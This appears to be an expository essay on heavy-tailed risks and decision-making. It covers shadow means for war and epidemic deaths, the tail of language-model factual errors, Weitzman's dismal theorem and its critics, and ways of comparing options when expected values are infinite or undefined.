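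### Wars, epidemics and the shadow mean

The number of deaths can't exceed the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use this limit to calculate a finite mean for a tail that seems to have none. They collected data on 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and the violence of Stalin's and Mao's regimes. They scaled each death toll to the world population of 2015, so the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, with an estimated 13 million deaths, counts as about 390 million.

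Their method first stretches the scale so that the ceiling moves to infinity. With a floor L and a ceiling H, a toll y becomes

z = L − H ln[(H − y)/(H − L)].

With the ceiling H at 7.2 billion, the transformation hardly changes any toll on record. For example, 73 million becomes 73.4 million. It stretches larger tolls much more, turning 3.6 billion into 5 billion and 7.1 billion into 31 billion. The stretched tolls have no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit an ordinary power-law tail to them. They then convert the fitted curve back to the original scale and calculate its mean, which is finite. They call this the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the record. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) contrasts this smooth transformation with cutting the distribution off at the ceiling.

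For conflicts with scaled tolls above 145,000, the estimated tail index is 0.63. The recorded tolls average 17.7 million, and the shadow mean is about twice as high, at 36.9 million. This ratio ranges from 1.9 to 2.9 as the threshold changes, and from 1.6 to 7.5 when the tolls are not scaled to population. In a later version of the study, which Taleb reprinted in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the estimated mean is at least three times the sample mean.

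The shadow mean accounts for conflicts missing from the record, but their contribution has to be estimated from the fitted curve. No conflict on the list killed more than 19% of the people then alive, yet under Cirillo and Taleb's reported parameters, roughly 60% of the shadow mean comes from conflicts that would exceed that share. The shadow mean is less sensitive to the ceiling, H. Raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the mean only to 40.4 million. At this tail index, the mean grows roughly as H^0.37, so if H were known only to within a factor of ten, the mean would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3. This sensitivity is tolerable for deaths, where the ceiling is known, but it would matter for financial losses.

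Cirillo and Taleb tested how sensitive the index is to bad data by resampling the conflicts 100,000 times, and the mean was finite in fewer than 0.5% of the samples. This is good evidence that the infinite mean is not due to a few wrong death tolls, but it does not show that the curve keeps its shape for death tolls between 19% and 100% of humanity.

Clauset objects to scaling war deaths by world population, because there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to the number of people alive. The mean is still infinite without the scaling, because the unscaled tolls give a tail index of 0.67. Clauset's own 51 wars between states give 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07, and pass the power-law test (p = 0.78). The objection casts more doubt on the size of the shadow mean. Clauset and colleagues also found that very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, which suggests that the tail for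 civil wars may bend downwards well before it reaches the ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb, however, fit one tail to civil wars and wars between states together.

The evidence for epidemics is thinner. Cirillo and Taleb applied the same method to their 72 epidemics, with a ceiling of 7.7 billion deaths. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million and the mean of the recorded tolls is 13.9 million. Including the smaller epidemics lowers these to 7 million and 4.9 million. Only 25 epidemics exceed 200,000 deaths, and the estimate of ξ = 1/α is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. Two standard errors either way gives a range for α of 0.38 to 1.7, and the mean is finite for any α above 1. Cirillo and Taleb still found an infinite mean after randomly changing every death toll by up to 20%, but this tests the effect of errors in the historical sources, not the effect of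 having so few epidemics.

Corral disputed that the tail follows a power law. One sign of an infinite mean is that the largest event remains a substantial share of the total even as the record grows. He found the same pattern when he simulated 72 epidemics from a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean. As he raised the threshold, the estimated α rose in both the real and simulated data, whereas it should level off for a true power law. The lognormal fit significantly better than the power law except when he included only the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths.

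Corral's mean is finite, but it isn't much easier to use. With his parameters, the lognormal has a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the recorded average. More than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill over 8 billion people. Excluding those lowers the mean to about 11 million, which is still higher than Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million. The two sides disagree about whether the unbounded curve has a mean, but both curves put the expected toll well above the recorded average.

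### Errors by language models

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) compared similar curves for errors by AI systems. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 open-weight language models, which anyone can download. Other language models scored the severity of each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). Three human raters also scored 519 of the answers, and ranking the models by tail shape using the human scores gave much the same order.

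A clean power law was not the best fit for any of the 21 sets of scores. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and an exponential for four. We can't conclude from this that the worst errors are less severe than a power law would imply, because the scale has only eight levels above zero. Wang says that claims about the extreme tail are "not available" on such a scale.

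We also can't tell from Wang's scores whether the harm has a heavy tail, because nobody has measured how much harm a point represents. Wang borrows his measure of tail shape from earthquakes. An earthquake's magnitude is a logarithm of its size, so an exponential distribution of magnitudes corresponds to a power law in size. In Wang's measure, the number of errors at or above a score s falls as 10^(−bs). If each extra point meant ten times as much harm, b would be the tail index of the harm, and the mean harm would be infinite when b was 1 or less. His estimates of b run from about 0.6 to 1.25. Two models with the same error rate of 58.6% had values of 0.66 and 1.12 on the human scores.

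This result also depended on the choice of threshold. When Wang let a fitting procedure choose a threshold for each model, larger models tended to have heavier tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and b. When he used the lowest threshold for every model, the correlation was +0.79, and larger models seemed to have lighter tails. He interprets both effects as real and suggests that larger models make fewer small slips, but that a higher proportion of their serious errors are fabrications.

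Wang also tested whether small events predict large ones, which the studies of wars and cyber losses could not do. He fitted the curve to errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, with a correlation of 0.44, but only four of the 21 predictions came within a factor of 1.5 of the true count. The other 17 were too low by more than that. The slope of the tail was about the same for easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and no fit to the easy ones could have revealed this.

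## Does a heavy tail justify unlimited spending on prevention?

When a harm has an infinite expected cost, cost-benefit analysis seems to favour any measure that makes the harm less likely, however expensive. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that such infinities can follow from ordinary economic assumptions, a result he called the dismal theorem. Economists have argued ever since about what, if anything, the infinity means for policy.

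### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is the value of the goods and services people use, minus any damage from climate change. Present consumption is 1 and future consumption is e^y. If y is 0, consumption stays the same, and each drop of 2.3 in y divides future consumption by about 10.

An extra unit of consumption matters more to people who have little. Economists usually express this with power utility, U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures risk aversion. The value of a small extra unit is its marginal utility, C^(−η), which here equals e^(−ηy). At η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth.

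How much should people today give up to deliver one small, guaranteed unit of consumption to the future? Leaving aside any discount for the delay, the answer is the expected value of e^(−ηy). If y follows a normal curve with mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this is

E[e^(−ηy)] = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

With μ = 0, s = 1 and η = 2, the answer is 7.4 units. It is finite because the normal density shrinks as e^(−y²/2s²), and for large drops in consumption the y² in that exponent outweighs the ηy in the exponent of marginal utility.

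However, the answer rises from 2,981 at s = 2 to about 66 million at s = 3, so if s is unknown, even a small probability of a large s can dominate the average.

Weitzman supposes that people start with a density for s proportional to s^(−k) and then learn from n observations, which could represent the findings of n scientific studies. As in his 2007 paper, their forecast for y is then a Student's t distribution, whose density falls only as |y|^(−(n+k)). As consumption falls, marginal utility grows in proportion to e^(η|y|), which eventually outgrows any power of |y|. The expected value of the guaranteed unit is therefore infinite for any finite n.

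The table below splits that expected value by the level of future consumption, with η = 2 and μ = 0. In the last column, people start from k = 1 and have learned about s from ten observations with an average squared deviation of 1.

| Future consumption, relative to today | Added to the expected value if s is known to be 1 | Added if people learn s from ten observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 to 1 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
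| 1/100 to 1/10 | 2.8 | 12 |
| 1/1,000 to 1/100 | 0.03 | 32 |
| 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 | 0.000003 | 164 |

The columns are nearly equal for falls of less than 90%, the only ones anyone is likely to have data on. The last column keeps growing further down the table, but in the bottom row, a person who now consumes $50,000 a year would be living on $5 to $50 a year. The infinity comes from levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive.

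Weitzman proved the theorem for a wide class of distributions, not just the normal. It holds even for some that limit how far consumption can fall once s is known, because an unknown s can stretch any such limit. It also holds for values of η other than 2, as long as risk aversion stays above some positive level as consumption approaches zero.

### A bound from the value of a statistical life

Weitzman did not recommend spending everything on prevention. He got a finite answer by setting a floor under consumption, D, that represents death. He based D on the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. If someone who consumes $50,000 a year would need $500 to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $500 × 10,000 = $5 million, or 100 times that person's yearly consumption.

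Let λ be this multiple. Under power utility with η above 1, it implies a floor of

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)),

which is 1/(1 + λ) when η = 2. Weitzman took 100 as a rough figure for individuals. The loss of civilisation presumably deserves a higher one, and he tried 1,000 while admitting that nobody knows the right number.

Applying these floors to the example above, and valuing an extra unit at any lower level of consumption as if consumption were at the floor, gives these results:

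| λ | Floor on consumption | Value of a guaranteed unit if s is known | Value if people learn s from ten observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1/100 | 7.4 | 22 |
| 1,000 | about 1/1,000 | 7.4 | 70 |
| 10,000 | about 1/10,000 | 7.4 | 380 |

The floor matters only when people have to learn s, and then it largely determines the answer. For any given floor, the answer approaches its true value as the amount of data, n, grows. But however much data there is, a low enough floor makes the answer as large as one likes.

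The floor also matters when the probability of disaster is known exactly. Suppose there is a probability p of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and a payment would eliminate that risk. With η = 2, the largest share of consumption worth paying is pλ/(1 + pλ). With the values from Weitzman's example, p = 1 in 200 and λ = 1,000, the share is 83%.

| Chance of the catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
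|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

None of these payments is unlimited. But when the share is small, a tenfold change in λ changes that share nearly tenfold, and we cannot determine the right λ from data on climate or asteroids.

### From an infinite price to a finite budget

Even if the first guaranteed unit of future consumption has infinite value, people need not give up everything they have, because the next unit is worth less once they have set some aside. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits this objection to the economists John Horowitz, Andreas Lange and Larry Karp.

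Suppose future consumption has a 99% chance of being 1 and is otherwise zero, and people can store goods that are sure to survive. With η = 2, the first stored unit has infinite expected value, because it might be all that anyone has. Yet the best amount to store is only about 13% of present consumption. If the chance of zero consumption is one in a million, the best amount is about 0.6%.

Millner accepts the argument but doubts that it applies to climate change, where no one can send a guaranteed unit to the future. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that a disaster is conceivable under many policies, and spending on emission cuts only changes the probabilities of different temperatures. He therefore asks how heavy the temperature tail can be before expected utility becomes infinitely negative.

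Suppose that consumption at a high temperature T falls as T^(−γ), so that a larger γ means more damage. For η above 1, the loss of utility then grows as T^(γ(η−1)). If the temperature has tail index α, the expected loss is finite only when

α > γ(η − 1).

One simple model of how the climate amplifies warming gives a tail index of 1. DICE, a well-known economic model of climate change, uses γ = 2, so with this tail the loss is finite only if η is below 1.5. Weitzman preferred a steeper damage function with γ of about 6.7, which lowers the limit to 1.15. The common choice of η = 2 is above both limits, so it makes the loss infinite.

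The best policy then depends on how far emission cuts can raise α. If some affordable cut raises it enough to make expected utility finite, people should spend at least what that cut costs, which is a finite amount. If no cut does, expected utility is infinitely negative under every policy and can't be used to rank them. Millner considers finding the best policy under a ceiling on temperature, then raising the ceiling step by step. If the best policy converges as the ceiling rises, it converges to giving up all present consumption. This comes closest to an argument for unlimited spending, but giving up all consumption would be a certain catastrophe, undertaken to avoid one that might never happen.

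Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that the original theorem contains no policy. A heavy tail matters to a decision only if at least one option would change the tail. For example, if the worst asteroid impacts would destroy everything and nothing could stop them, they would make expected utility infinitely negative without affecting any choice.

The theorem does not support strict climate policy by default either. Tol, in *Decision making with fat tails*, argues that it shows only that cost-benefit analysis fails in certain circumstances, and that Weitzman offers no replacement. An arbitrarily large carbon tax would do great harm, because economies cannot do without fossil fuels in the short run. Tol tried four other decision rules in a climate model. The resulting taxes ranged widely, from $10 to $340 per tonne of carbon, but none was arbitrarily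 large.

### How heavy does the tail have to be?

Nordhaus also argues that the theorem requires much more than a heavy tail. Marginal utility must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and very low consumption must be likely enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. He illustrates the second condition by applying the power law to consumption itself. If the probability that consumption falls below c is proportional to c^α, expected marginal utility is finite whenever α is greater than η.

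Weitzman instead assumes that the logarithm of consumption follows a power law, which makes extreme falls far more likely. A fall to 1/100,000,000 of today's consumption is twice as large on a logarithmic scale as a fall to 1/10,000, so with a tail index of 10 for the logarithm, it is only about 1,000 times less likely. With a tail index of 3 for consumption itself, it is a trillion times less likely.

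To see which is more realistic, Nordhaus looked at changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in about 11% of these periods. The tail index for these declines was 4.22, well above the usual values of η. For falls of more than 70%, the index was only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75.

Nordhaus concludes that the tail is too thin for the theorem to apply, because he takes an index of 3 to require η of at least 4. This mixes up the two exponents, which differ by one. His estimates describe cumulative probabilities, so an index of 3 requires η of only 3. For the deepest falls, η = 2 is within one standard error of the threshold. The very deepest falls come from overlapping periods in a single country, Liberia, so the true uncertainty is larger. The data also describe countries that could trade with and get help from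 a functioning world economy, which they could not do in a global collapse.

Anthoff and Tol (2022), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for the heavy tail in economic models instead. From the output of three widely used models, they estimated the tail index of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne. The results from two models did not support the theorem, while those from the third supported it at low discount rates. A collection of previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

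These results depend on the models' assumptions about extreme warming, which nobody has observed. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows that the damage function in DICE cuts world output by only 19% at 10°C of warming. With that loss, people would still be 44 times as rich as today after two centuries of 2% annual growth, instead of 55 times. Yet he cites research suggesting that warming of 11 to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population to occasional heat that kills within about six hours. If a model assumes such mild damage, its distribution of losses can have a thin tail even when its distribution of temperatures has a heavy one.

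### Utility functions that stay finite

Heavy tails cause problems for power utility well beyond climate economics. According to Nordhaus, the economist John Geweke showed in 2001 that a small change in what people know can determine whether expected power utility is finite. If consumption is lognormal with a known mean and variance, expected utility is finite for every η, but if people have to learn the mean and variance from data, it is infinitely negative for η above 1.

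Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, conclude that Weitzman combined an incompatible utility function and probability distribution. Power utility meets neither of the two conditions they prove necessary. For expected utility to be finite under every distribution, utility must have both an upper and a lower limit. For a guaranteed future unit of consumption to have a finite value under every distribution, marginal utility must be finite at zero consumption, at least for the usual kinds of risk aversion.

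They then put two functions that pass into a simplified version of DICE. One of them, "Pareto utility", resembles power utility at normal levels of consumption but has a finite slope at zero. When they replaced a normal shock to the economy with a heavier-tailed Student's t shock, the chance that half the world would fall into extreme poverty rose by a factor of about 43,000, but the optimal cut in current emissions stayed at 9.1%.

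Ikefuji and colleagues regard this stability as a strength, but it comes partly from the model's assumptions. Policy does not change the distribution of the shock, so cutting emissions cannot thin its tail. The utility function also limits how bad a collapse can be. With their parameters, an extra unit of consumption is worth 56 times as much at zero consumption as at the normal level. Under power utility with η = 2, the ratio reaches 56 when consumption falls by 87%, and it keeps rising as consumption falls further.

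Millner proposes another function with a finite slope at zero,

U(C) = ζ(ν + C/η)^(1−η),

where ζ is a constant that gives utility the right sign and ν controls how steep the function becomes near zero. In his example, with η = 4 and an extremely heavy tail, the value of a guaranteed unit changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1. Above 1 it hardly changes, and he suggests using values in that range. But at ν = 1, an extra unit is worth only 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's average consumption. Anyone who finds that too low has to choose a smaller ν, and the answer becomes sensitive again.

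Millner replies that sensitivity in the value of an outcome need not affect the choice between policies. He relies on a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky that, if utility is bounded, sufficiently unlikely events cannot change which of two options is better. How unlikely they have to be depends on the bound. Suppose one policy is better by 0.01 units of expected utility, and utility can vary by 10,000 units. Changing what happens in an event of probability ε can alter the difference between the policies' expected utilities by at most 20,000ε, so only events with a chance below 1 in 2 million are certain not to change which policy is better. If utility can vary by a thousand times as much, the limit is 1 in 2 billion.

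Choosing a utility function for society is harder still, because people differ in how much they fear disaster. Millner gives an example in which each person's utility is bounded but the sum over the population is infinitely negative at a positive level of consumption. A few extremely risk-averse people, with ever larger bounds, dominate the sum. This is a reason not to infer society's view from a small sample, but the infinite sum depends on how the utilities are weighted. Rescaling each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 makes the total finite.

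The models also leave out the deaths that a real collapse would cause. Weitzman's function measures the average utility of living people, and lets their consumption fall towards zero without reducing their number. Millner prefers to multiply the number of people by the amount by which their average utility exceeds a fixed "critical level". Extinction then scores zero instead of minus infinity, because the population is zero. The loss is the value of the lives that people would otherwise have had, which is large but finite.

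### What a ceiling does

Several critics tried to remove the infinity by limiting the temperature. Weitzman had guessed that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually bring a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objects that Weitzman averaged the extreme estimates of 22 studies, even though combining independent studies should narrow the uncertainty. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records to derive an upper limit of about 11°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

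However, the ceiling has to be on how bad the outcome can be, and a ceiling on temperature does not necessarily provide one. Millner notes that standard damage functions leave some consumption at any temperature, even the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some temperature below the ceiling, then under power utility with η of 1 or more the expected loss is again infinite, however small the chance of reaching that temperature.

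Such a ceiling surely exists, because humanity is finite and people accept small risks of death for finite sums of money. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under power utility with η above 1, the payment would be worthwhile even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Almost nobody would agree to pay at those odds, so an infinite loss poorly describes what people value.

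Weitzman came to accept that a heavy tail does not justify unlimited spending. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), he calls an infinite social cost of carbon "an absurd result" and says that something must be very wrong with the model behind it. He suggests that the tail may not be heavy enough, that power utility may not apply near zero, or that the worst outcomes may lie too far in the future. He keeps the theorem as a "cautionary tale" about ignoring extremes, and warns that cutting off a heavy tail still leaves the answer sensitive to where the cut-off is placed.

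The ceiling therefore rules out unlimited spending, but the right amount to spend may still depend on where the ceiling is set. Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether it does, using earthquake building codes as an example. Planners first find the best distance between houses and a fault while ignoring earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years. They then repeat this with cutoffs of one in 1,000 years, one in 10,000 years, and so on. If the distance levels off, they can stop, because a higher ceiling would not change the plan. If it keeps growing, the plan depends on the ceiling, and they need a reason for the one they choose.

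Cato (2020), in *From the St. Petersburg paradox to the dismal theorem*, compares Weitzman's result with the much older St Petersburg game, a gamble whose prizes double each time their chances halve. A catastrophe has the same structure if consumption falls to 1/2 with probability 1/2, to 1/4 with probability 1/4, and so on. At η = 1, marginal utility doubles at each step as the probability halves, so every step adds 1 to expected marginal utility and the total has no limit.

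A ceiling works fairly well in this case because squaring the floor on consumption only doubles the answer. Stopping after 20 steps, when consumption is about a millionth of today's, gives a total of 20, and stopping after 40 steps, at about a trillionth, gives 40. In the example with ten observations and η = 2, by contrast, squaring the floor from 1/100 to 1/10,000 multiplies the answer by 17.

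## How can options be compared when expected values are infinite or undefined?

The St Petersburg game, which Cato compared with the dismal theorem, is the oldest example of an infinite expected value. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, and someone maximising expected value would pay any price for a ticket. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, guess that most people would pay no more than $25.

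An infinite average also hides differences that matter. Adding $1 to every prize improves the game, but the average is still infinite. Similarly, halving the chance of a disaster with an infinite expected loss leaves the expected loss infinite.

### Sums that depend on their order

Some gambles have no average at all, not even an infinite one. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described one in 2004, the Pasadena game. A player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and pays 2^n/n dollars when n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability, 1/2^n, gives the series

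1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the series adds up to ln 2, or about 0.69. But the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so the total depends on the order. Repeatedly adding the next p gains and then the next q losses gives a total of ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q).

| Order of adding | Total |
|---|---|
| One gain, then one loss | 0.69 |
| Two gains, then one loss | 1.04 |
| One gain, then two losses | 0.35 |
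| One gain, then four losses | 0 |

Adding the probability-weighted payoffs in a different order can give any total. A gamble's possible outcomes have no natural order, so there is no reason to treat any one of these totals as the expected value.

The Cauchy distribution has the same problem. Its density is 1/(π(1 + v²)), a symmetric hump around zero with a tail index of 1 on each side. If we ignore results below −V and above V, the average is zero. If we instead ignore results below −V and above 2V, the average approaches ln 2/π, about 0.22, as V grows.

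An expected value is undefined only when gains and losses both have very heavy tails. A harm with no possible gains therefore has an expected loss that is either finite or infinite. The future as a whole may have heavy tails on both sides, because it could turn out extremely well or extremely badly.

### Adding up the value of the future

*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that three popular moral claims together make every real choice impossible to evaluate. The claims are that a life counts equally whenever and wherever it is lived, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all its lives, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

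The argument starts from a point in the distant future beyond which we can predict almost nothing from present evidence. If life survives until then, it may be spread over many clusters, such as distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe eventually carries these clusters so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. Each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as large a chance of founding a new one. Total value is proportional to the sum of the years that each cluster lasts. But life in the clusters may be good or miserable, so the total is equally likely to be positive or negative.

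Wilkinson replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler one that behaves similarly, the "Aquila game". Its density is a/(b + |v|^1.5), where a and b are positive constants, so its tail index is 0.5 on each side and it has no expected value. Any gamble that has some chance of leading to the Aquila game also has no expected value. If choosing either of two breakfast cereals carried such a chance, both choices would have undefined expected values. Judged by expected value, neither cereal would be better than the other, nor would they be equally good.

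Wilkinson gives the same answer to several doubts about the model, such as that growth might not be able to continue forever or that some disaster could strike every cluster at once. These limits might not exist, and even a small probability that the model is right gives the whole forecast the model's tails. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the distribution becomes lopsided, but its average is still undefined.

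Suppose clusters die out at rate μ and found new ones at rate λ. The model gives a tail index of 0.5 only when the two rates are exactly equal. If μ is larger, one cluster and its descendants last an expected 1/(μ − λ) years in total, which is finite. If λ is larger, there is a chance of 1 − μ/λ that they never die out, and Wilkinson sets infinite totals aside. Uncertainty about the rates can still make the average infinite, much as uncertainty about scale did earlier. The expected total grows without limit as the gap between the rates closes, so if small gaps are about as likely as slightly larger ones, the average over all the gaps is infinite.

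The argument depends most on refusing to give such models zero probability. Wilkinson considers a simpler argument, that someone might one day play the Pasadena game, and finds it weak because it depends on the same refusal. A person may know that nobody will ever play the game. And even if every possible outcome deserves some probability, it does not follow that every possible probability distribution does. Defenders of expected value could say the same about the model of clusters. Wilkinson replies that it would be wildly overconfident to rule out survival into the distant future. That is plausible, but the model's heavy tail requires growth with no known limit as well as survival.

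### Extending expected value

Several philosophers have tried to keep expected value where it exists and add rules for the cases where it does not.

Mark Colyvan proposed comparing options by their expected difference instead of their separate averages. A later version of this relative expectation theory matches the worst result of one option with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and so on, then averages the differences. If every payoff in the Pasadena game rises by $1, the difference is always $1, so the improved game is better. By the same method, saving a life today is an improvement if it leaves the distant future unchanged. The method fails when an action changes the chance that a distant future exists, because some of the matched differences are then hugely positive and others hugely negative, and their average is undefined.

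Kenny Easwaran suggested looking at a gamble's average payoff over repeated plays. The gamble's weak expectation is the number that this average is very likely to be close to after enough plays. For the Pasadena game, it is ln 2. If play continues forever, the average will eventually rise above any given number and fall below any given number, but after any particular large number of plays it is probably near ln 2.

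Sprenger and Heesen object that this amounts to ignoring very unlikely results, and that the choice of which ones to ignore is arbitrary, since ignoring only the worst makes the game infinitely good and ignoring only the best makes it infinitely bad. They can defend ln 2 only by assuming that the value of money has an upper and a lower limit. People with different bounded value functions will then agree on a price close to ln 2 for the average of many plays, though they can still disagree about a single play. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) also uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor guide to playing once.

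Weak expectations are of little help with heavy-tailed harms. A gamble X has one only if x × P(|X| > x) shrinks to zero as x grows. In the Pasadena game this product shrinks to zero slowly. For the Cauchy distribution it approaches 2/π, and for any power law with a tail index below 1 it grows, so neither has a weak expectation. Averaging many Cauchy results doesn't reduce their spread, and averaging many Aquila results increases it.

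Easwaran's other proposal, the principal value, ignores results below −n or above n, averages the rest, and then lets n grow. A symmetric Aquila game gets a value of zero. But the value depends on the choice of cut-offs, as the Cauchy example showed. And when good futures are more likely than bad ones, the average grows in proportion to √n and has no finite limit, so two such games both get an infinite value even if one is clearly better.

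Wilkinson's own repair cuts off probabilities instead of values. It ignores the best and worst results with a combined probability of 2ε, half at each end, averages the rest, and lets ε shrink to zero. For lopsided games, it applies this procedure to the matched differences that relative expectation theory uses. The formula for comparing options A and B is

lim (ε → 0) ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of [v_A(P) − v_B(P)] dP,

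where v_A(P) is the value that option A has probability P of not exceeding. Option A is at least as good as option B if the limit is zero or more. This method can rank the options in all of Wilkinson's test cases, including those that change the chance of survival, the quality of the future and the welfare of people today all at once.

Wilkinson defends trimming the two ends equally as the only way of trimming probabilities that always values a symmetric gamble at its midpoint. Without that defence, the choice may look as arbitrary as choosing an order for the Pasadena series. The method violates independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which is better. Wilkinson replies that any theory that satisfies independence here must give up some other very plausible principle.

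The practical results are harder to accept. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the slightest increase in the chance of survival outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today. If bad futures are more likely, the same increase is worse than any finite harm to them. If the two are equally likely, it has no value. The decision therefore depends on whether the distant future is more likely to be good or bad, and under the model's assumptions, we know almost nothing about that.

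Options can also be compared by giving extreme results less weight, using a utility function that flattens in both directions. The function must flatten quickly enough for expected utility to exist. If utility grows as |v|^k, an Aquila game has a tail index of 0.5/k in utility, so its expected utility exists only when k is below 0.5. A cube root meets this condition, but the square root, which Wilkinson offers as an example in a manuscript of the paper, narrowly misses it because its k is exactly 0.5.

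### Dominance without averages

Stochastic dominance can rank some options without using expected values. Option A stochastically dominates option B if A is no more likely than B to exceed any given level of harm, and is less likely to exceed at least one level. Under almost every theory of rational choice, choosing a dominated option is irrational.

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening. If it happens, the loss L is at least $1 million and follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8. A safeguard would cut the chance to 1%. For any x above $1 million,

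- without the safeguard, P(loss > x) = 0.02 × ($1 million/x)^0.8
- with the safeguard, P(loss > x) = 0.01 × ($1 million/x)^0.8.

The expected loss is infinite with or without the safeguard, but the safeguard halves the chance of exceeding any given loss. So if it is free, using it stochastically dominates going without it.

If the safeguard costs even $1,000, it no longer dominates, because the chance of losing more than $500 is 100% with it and 2% without it. Going without the safeguard never dominates, however expensive the safeguard is. At $1 billion, the safeguard still lowers the chance of losing more than about $1.7 billion. Someone who relies on dominance alone may therefore buy the safeguard at any price or refuse it at any price above zero.

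Relative expectation theory and Wilkinson's method lead to the opposite extreme, favouring the safeguard at any finite price. The matched differences between the two loss distributions have an infinite average, which remains infinite after subtracting the safeguard's cost. Both methods therefore recommend the unlimited spending that critics of the dismal theorem rejected.

### How background uncertainty restores dominance

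The safeguard's buyers also face gains and losses unrelated to the event. If they care about the total, they should compare the options after adding these background gains and losses to both.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that if one gamble has a higher finite mean than another, adding some independent background risk to both makes the first stochastically dominate the second. The difference between the two means equals the total area between the gambles' cumulative probability curves, counting area as negative where the worse gamble is more likely to exceed a given payoff. Adding the background risk replaces the gap at each point with a weighted average of the gaps around it. If the background risk is spread out enough, with thick enough tails, this average favours the better gamble at every point.

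A background risk of ordinary size can be enough to make one option dominant. For a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10, Pomatto and colleagues found a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes accepting the bet dominant. They compare its size to the risk of unemployment or of changes in house prices. The background risk is drawn from a normal distribution with 99% probability and from a heavier-tailed distribution otherwise.

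Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives a condition for whether a particular background is wide enough. In one of his examples, Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe, can choose between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 years. The gamble has the higher mean, 150 years, but neither option dominates. Then a magic box adds a random number of happy or unhappy years to whatever he chooses. The number follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 years and exponential tails on both sides.

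The condition uses the difference between the options in the chance of getting at least x years, summed over all x, with gains and losses kept separate. The gamble's chance is 10 percentage points higher from 100 to 1,500 years, so its upside is 0.1 × 1,400 = 140. Its chance is 90 points lower from 0 to 100 years, so its downside is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The ratio of upside to downside is 1.56. The gamble dominates if this ratio is greater than the largest factor by which the background density can change over the range of possible payoffs, here 1,500 years. With the box, that factor is e^(1,500/10,000), or 1.16, so the gamble gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any given number of years.

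Widening the background brings the factor closer to 1, so the ranking by dominance approaches the ranking by expected value. This holds only if the tails are at least as heavy as those of an exponential distribution.

Neither theorem covers the safeguard directly, because Pomatto and colleagues assume finite means and Tarsney's condition needs a limited range of payoffs. But the comparison can be worked out directly. Let B be the background loss, with gains counted as negative losses, and let c be the price. To within about 1%, the safeguard dominates if, for every x,

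0.01 × P(x − L < B ≤ x) is greater than P(x − c < B ≤ x).

The left side is the chance that the safeguard keeps the total loss from rising above x, and the right side is the chance that its price pushes the total above x. If the background follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, the highest prices at which the safeguard dominates are roughly these:

| Range containing half of the background outcomes | Highest price at which the safeguard dominates |
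|---|---|
| −$10 million to $10 million | $35,000 |
| −$1 billion to $1 billion | $148,000 |
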